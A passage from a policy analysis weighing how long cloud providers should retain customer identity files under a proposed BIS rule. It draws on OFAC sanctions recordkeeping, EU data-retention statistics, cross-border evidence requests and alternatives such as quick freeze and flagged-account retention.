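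A provider's lawyers might therefore tell it to keep every file for ten years, whatever minimum BIS chose. Others might prefer to delete files after two years, since an old file can prove a violation as easily as disprove one, and thieves might steal it while it is stored. A provider could also delete the passport copies and keep only a short record of each check, with its date and result. European limits on storing personal data would make it hard to justify keeping files on customers in Europe for ten years.

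The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, responded to the same change by raising its retention period for sanctions records from five years to ten to match the new time limit. The longer period, set out in OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025), took effect on 12 March 2025.

OFAC received three relevant comments and made no changes. One asked for more time to buy storage, and OFAC replied that six months' notice was enough. Another said that an EU directive on money laundering requires banks to delete transaction records five years after a customer leaves. OFAC acknowledged the "potential tension" and said that, under its enforcement guidelines, it already considers conflicts of law when assessing a possible violation. A bank still can't follow both rules, but OFAC's reply gives companies something to cite in their defence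 and is more candid than BIS's reply on privacy law in the 2024 proposal.

If Commerce used the same reasoning to justify ten years for cloud providers, it would fit poorly, because OFAC wants records that show whether a company obeyed the sanctions, while BIS said it wanted identity files so that police could find intruders. A ten-year rule would also intrude heavily on privacy. A provider that closes 1,000 foreign customers' accounts a year would hold about 10,000 files on former customers, compared with 2,000 under the proposal. Commerce could check compliance with far fewer records, such as the written program, the yearly certifications and a sample of files.

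### Requests to other countries

If a foreign reseller such as Vouga, the invented company in Porto, has the file, American prosecutors normally need mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain evidence. In 2014, the Council of Europe committee that oversees the Convention on Cybercrime found that responses normally took six to 24 months. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Barack Obama estimated that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Both figures are more than a decade old.

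If Vouga closed the attacker's account on 1 March 2027 and kept the file for exactly two years, a request that took six months would have to leave Washington by 1 September 2028, and one that took 24 months would have to leave on the day the account closed. American prosecutors can ask a court to suspend the statute of limitations while they wait, but BIS did not propose a similar suspension of the file's retention period.

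A quick freeze, the European equivalent of a preservation request, would help. The Convention on Cybercrime lets one country ask another to freeze data before sending the full request. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that a freeze in Portugal lasts three months and is renewable up to a year. If Portugal froze Vouga's file in February 2029, a request that took ten months could still succeed, but one that took two years might not.

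Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let authorities in one EU country order a provider in another to preserve or hand over data. The FBI cannot use it. Like any request for existing data, such an order works only if the provider still has the data.

### How old the records are when police ask

The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) has the most detailed figures on the age of requested records. The directive, now defunct, made telephone and internet companies keep records for between six months and two years, and made governments report how old the records were when police asked for them.

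Nine countries supplied a full breakdown for 2008: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Ireland, Spain, Cyprus, Latvia, Malta and the United Kingdom.

| Age at first request | Fixed telephone | Mobile telephone | Internet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 61% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Over 1 year | 3% | 1% | 7% | 2% |

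The European Commission put the share of records police requested that were six months old or less at around 90 percent, although the table gives 86 percent. For internet records, which are the closest to a cloud provider's sign-in log, the share was only 75 percent, and 7 percent were more than a year old. Governments explained that police often find a name through telephone records before looking for that person's internet connections. They also said older records mattered most in cases of organised crime, terrorism and complex fraud.

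Newer figures are less detailed. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2020 study for the Commission, which found that police most often asked for data up to a year old in countries with compulsory retention and for data three to six months old in countries without it. Only Estonia and Germany could break their requests down by age, and most of the data requested in both countries was no more than six months old.

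These numbers depend partly on how long companies keep records, so they are weaker evidence than they first appear for the 90-day limit that the software association BSA wanted, or for a period well under two years. Police can't obtain records that a company has deleted, and they soon stop asking for them. If every company deleted its records at six months, nearly all successful requests would be for records less than six months old, however badly police wanted older ones. The 2020 study found a difference between countries with and without compulsory retention, as one would expect if police ask for records they know exist.

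Estonia provides some evidence on the other side. Companies there must keep the data for 12 months, yet most requests are for data from the latest six, so police do seem to want recent records in most cases. The Estonian figures can't show how often police would have asked for 18-month-old records.

The 2008 figures have a similar problem for internet records. Countries could postpone the directive's internet rules until March 2009, so in some places no law yet required companies to keep the older internet records police might have wanted. Mobile requests are also overrepresented in the total, because police in some countries sent the same request to every large mobile operator.

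Failed requests would be better evidence, and the directive required governments to report those too. According to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), the EU's police and prosecution agencies, Europol and Eurojust, warned in 2025 that companies routinely delete traffic data before requests arrive. The two agencies represent investigators who want longer retention, but Commerce could test the claim in the US by asking the FBI how often American cloud providers reply that they no longer have a record.

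The telephone percentages are also hard to apply to cloud identity files. The European figures measure age from the day of the call or connection, while BIS would start the retention period at the end of the account, when some sign-in records could already be years old. Fewer than 1 percent of the European requests were for data in another member state, so the figures include very little of the delay that comes with foreign intruders and resellers.

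A closer equivalent to the identity file is the subscriber data, such as a customer's name and address, that telephone and internet companies in Germany keep during the contract and for one year afterwards. BIS proposed the same structure, but with two years afterwards instead of one.

There is also no good evidence on how much retention helps. Police who answered the 2020 study couldn't provide reliable figures on how many cases had depended on retained data. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 EU countries, which found that crime fell, but only a year or more after retention laws began. The drop apparently came from deterrence rather than more arrests. If that is right, the benefit may be smaller for cloud identity files, because an intruder in a country that won't extradite has less reason to fear being identified.

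Most EU governments favoured keeping communications data for one year, and no less than six months, according to the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Outcome Paper* (2025), which summarises written answers from 15 countries and a meeting of all of them. Some asked for longer in serious or complex cases. Governments also suggested extending any new law to hosting and cloud storage companies. The European Commission had not published its assessment of a new law by July 2026, and whether it will propose one is uncertain.

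### Preservation requests without a retention rule

Commerce could drop the fixed retention period and rely on preservation requests instead. Providers would store almost nothing extra and would not have to keep the passports of customers the police never ask about. European privacy groups prefer this approach for communications data.

A preservation request, or "quick freeze", can save only the records that a provider already keeps for its own purposes. European governments told the Council of the European Union that companies typically keep communications data for a few days to six months for business purposes. Many also said that a quick freeze should complement retention, not replace it. American cloud companies may keep records longer. When the FBI looked, Vultr had over six years of payment history on one alleged intruder, and a preservation request would have saved it without any new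 rule. Such a request would rarely save ownership details or passport checks, because few providers collect them.

Getting the records also depends on discovering the intrusion early. When a victim takes a year to notice an intruder, as happened on average in the BRICKSTORM cases, the provider may already have deleted its records.

### Different periods for different records

BIS could instead set a separate retention period for each kind of record. A provider might delete passport scans once it has verified the customer, keep each sign-in record for a year, and keep names and payment details for five years after the account closes. Long-standing customers would benefit most, because their providers would not have to store a decade of sign-ins.

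French law already makes telephone and internet companies keep a customer's civil identity for five years after the contract ends, payment details for one year after it ends, and internet addresses for one year after each connection. But keeping names longer than payment details may be the wrong order for investigating intruders. Zhou Shuai's alleged Vultr account was in a false name, but most of the cards used to pay for it were in his own name. A rule for cloud providers should probably require them to keep payment records at least as long as names.

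It is harder to decide how long providers should keep the sign-in log. The log takes up the most space and reveals the most about ordinary staff, so it is the obvious record to keep for less time. But matching sign-ins helped the FBI connect several accounts to Yin Kecheng, and if each entry were deleted after a year, investigators would lose the oldest matches first.

Separate periods would probably not save providers much money. The European Commission's 2011 report cites an estimate that an internet company with half a million customers would spend about €375,000 on a retention system in the first year and €9,870 a month after that. A system for finding the data when police asked would cost another €131,000 to set up and €28,960 a month to run. Keeping less data would not reduce either setup cost by much, and a provider would need extra software to track several deletion dates for each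 customer. Most EU governments were open to separate periods but warned that having them would make the rules harder for companies to apply.

### Longer retention for flagged accounts

Commerce could also set a short retention period for most customers and a longer one for accounts with warning signs. BIS's proposal already contains a basis for this. According to the National Law Review, a provider would have to state in its program when it will close an account, or watch it more closely, after failing to verify a customer. A failed check, a complaint from a victim or a suspension for abuse could each trigger five years' retention.

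This would reduce the number of files held on former customers. If Tarn closed the accounts of 1,000 foreign customers a year, kept the files of the 30 it had flagged for five years and kept the rest for one, it would hold about 1,120 files instead of 2,000. However, it would need staff to review the flags and a way for customers to challenge them. A company that had recently moved office might fail an address check and have its file kept for five years.

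The larger problem is that a careful intruder doesn't trigger a flag. EU governments raised the same objection to keeping data only on people with criminal records, which would miss first-time offenders and anyone using another person's identity. The file of an intruder with a good stolen passport would be kept for less time than that of an honest customer with an outdated address.

Providers would also have wide discretion, which could cause legal trouble in Europe. Belgium lets communications companies keep certain data to fight fraud and misuse of their networks, and in some circumstances the companies can decide which data they need and extend the retention period themselves. On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, drew attention to that discretion and proposed that the court find several of the Belgian rules contrary to EU law (Court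 of Justice of the European Union, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the court, and the Belgian rules cover communications companies, not cloud resellers like Vouga. BIS could reduce the risk by listing the events that trigger longer retention and setting a fixed end date.
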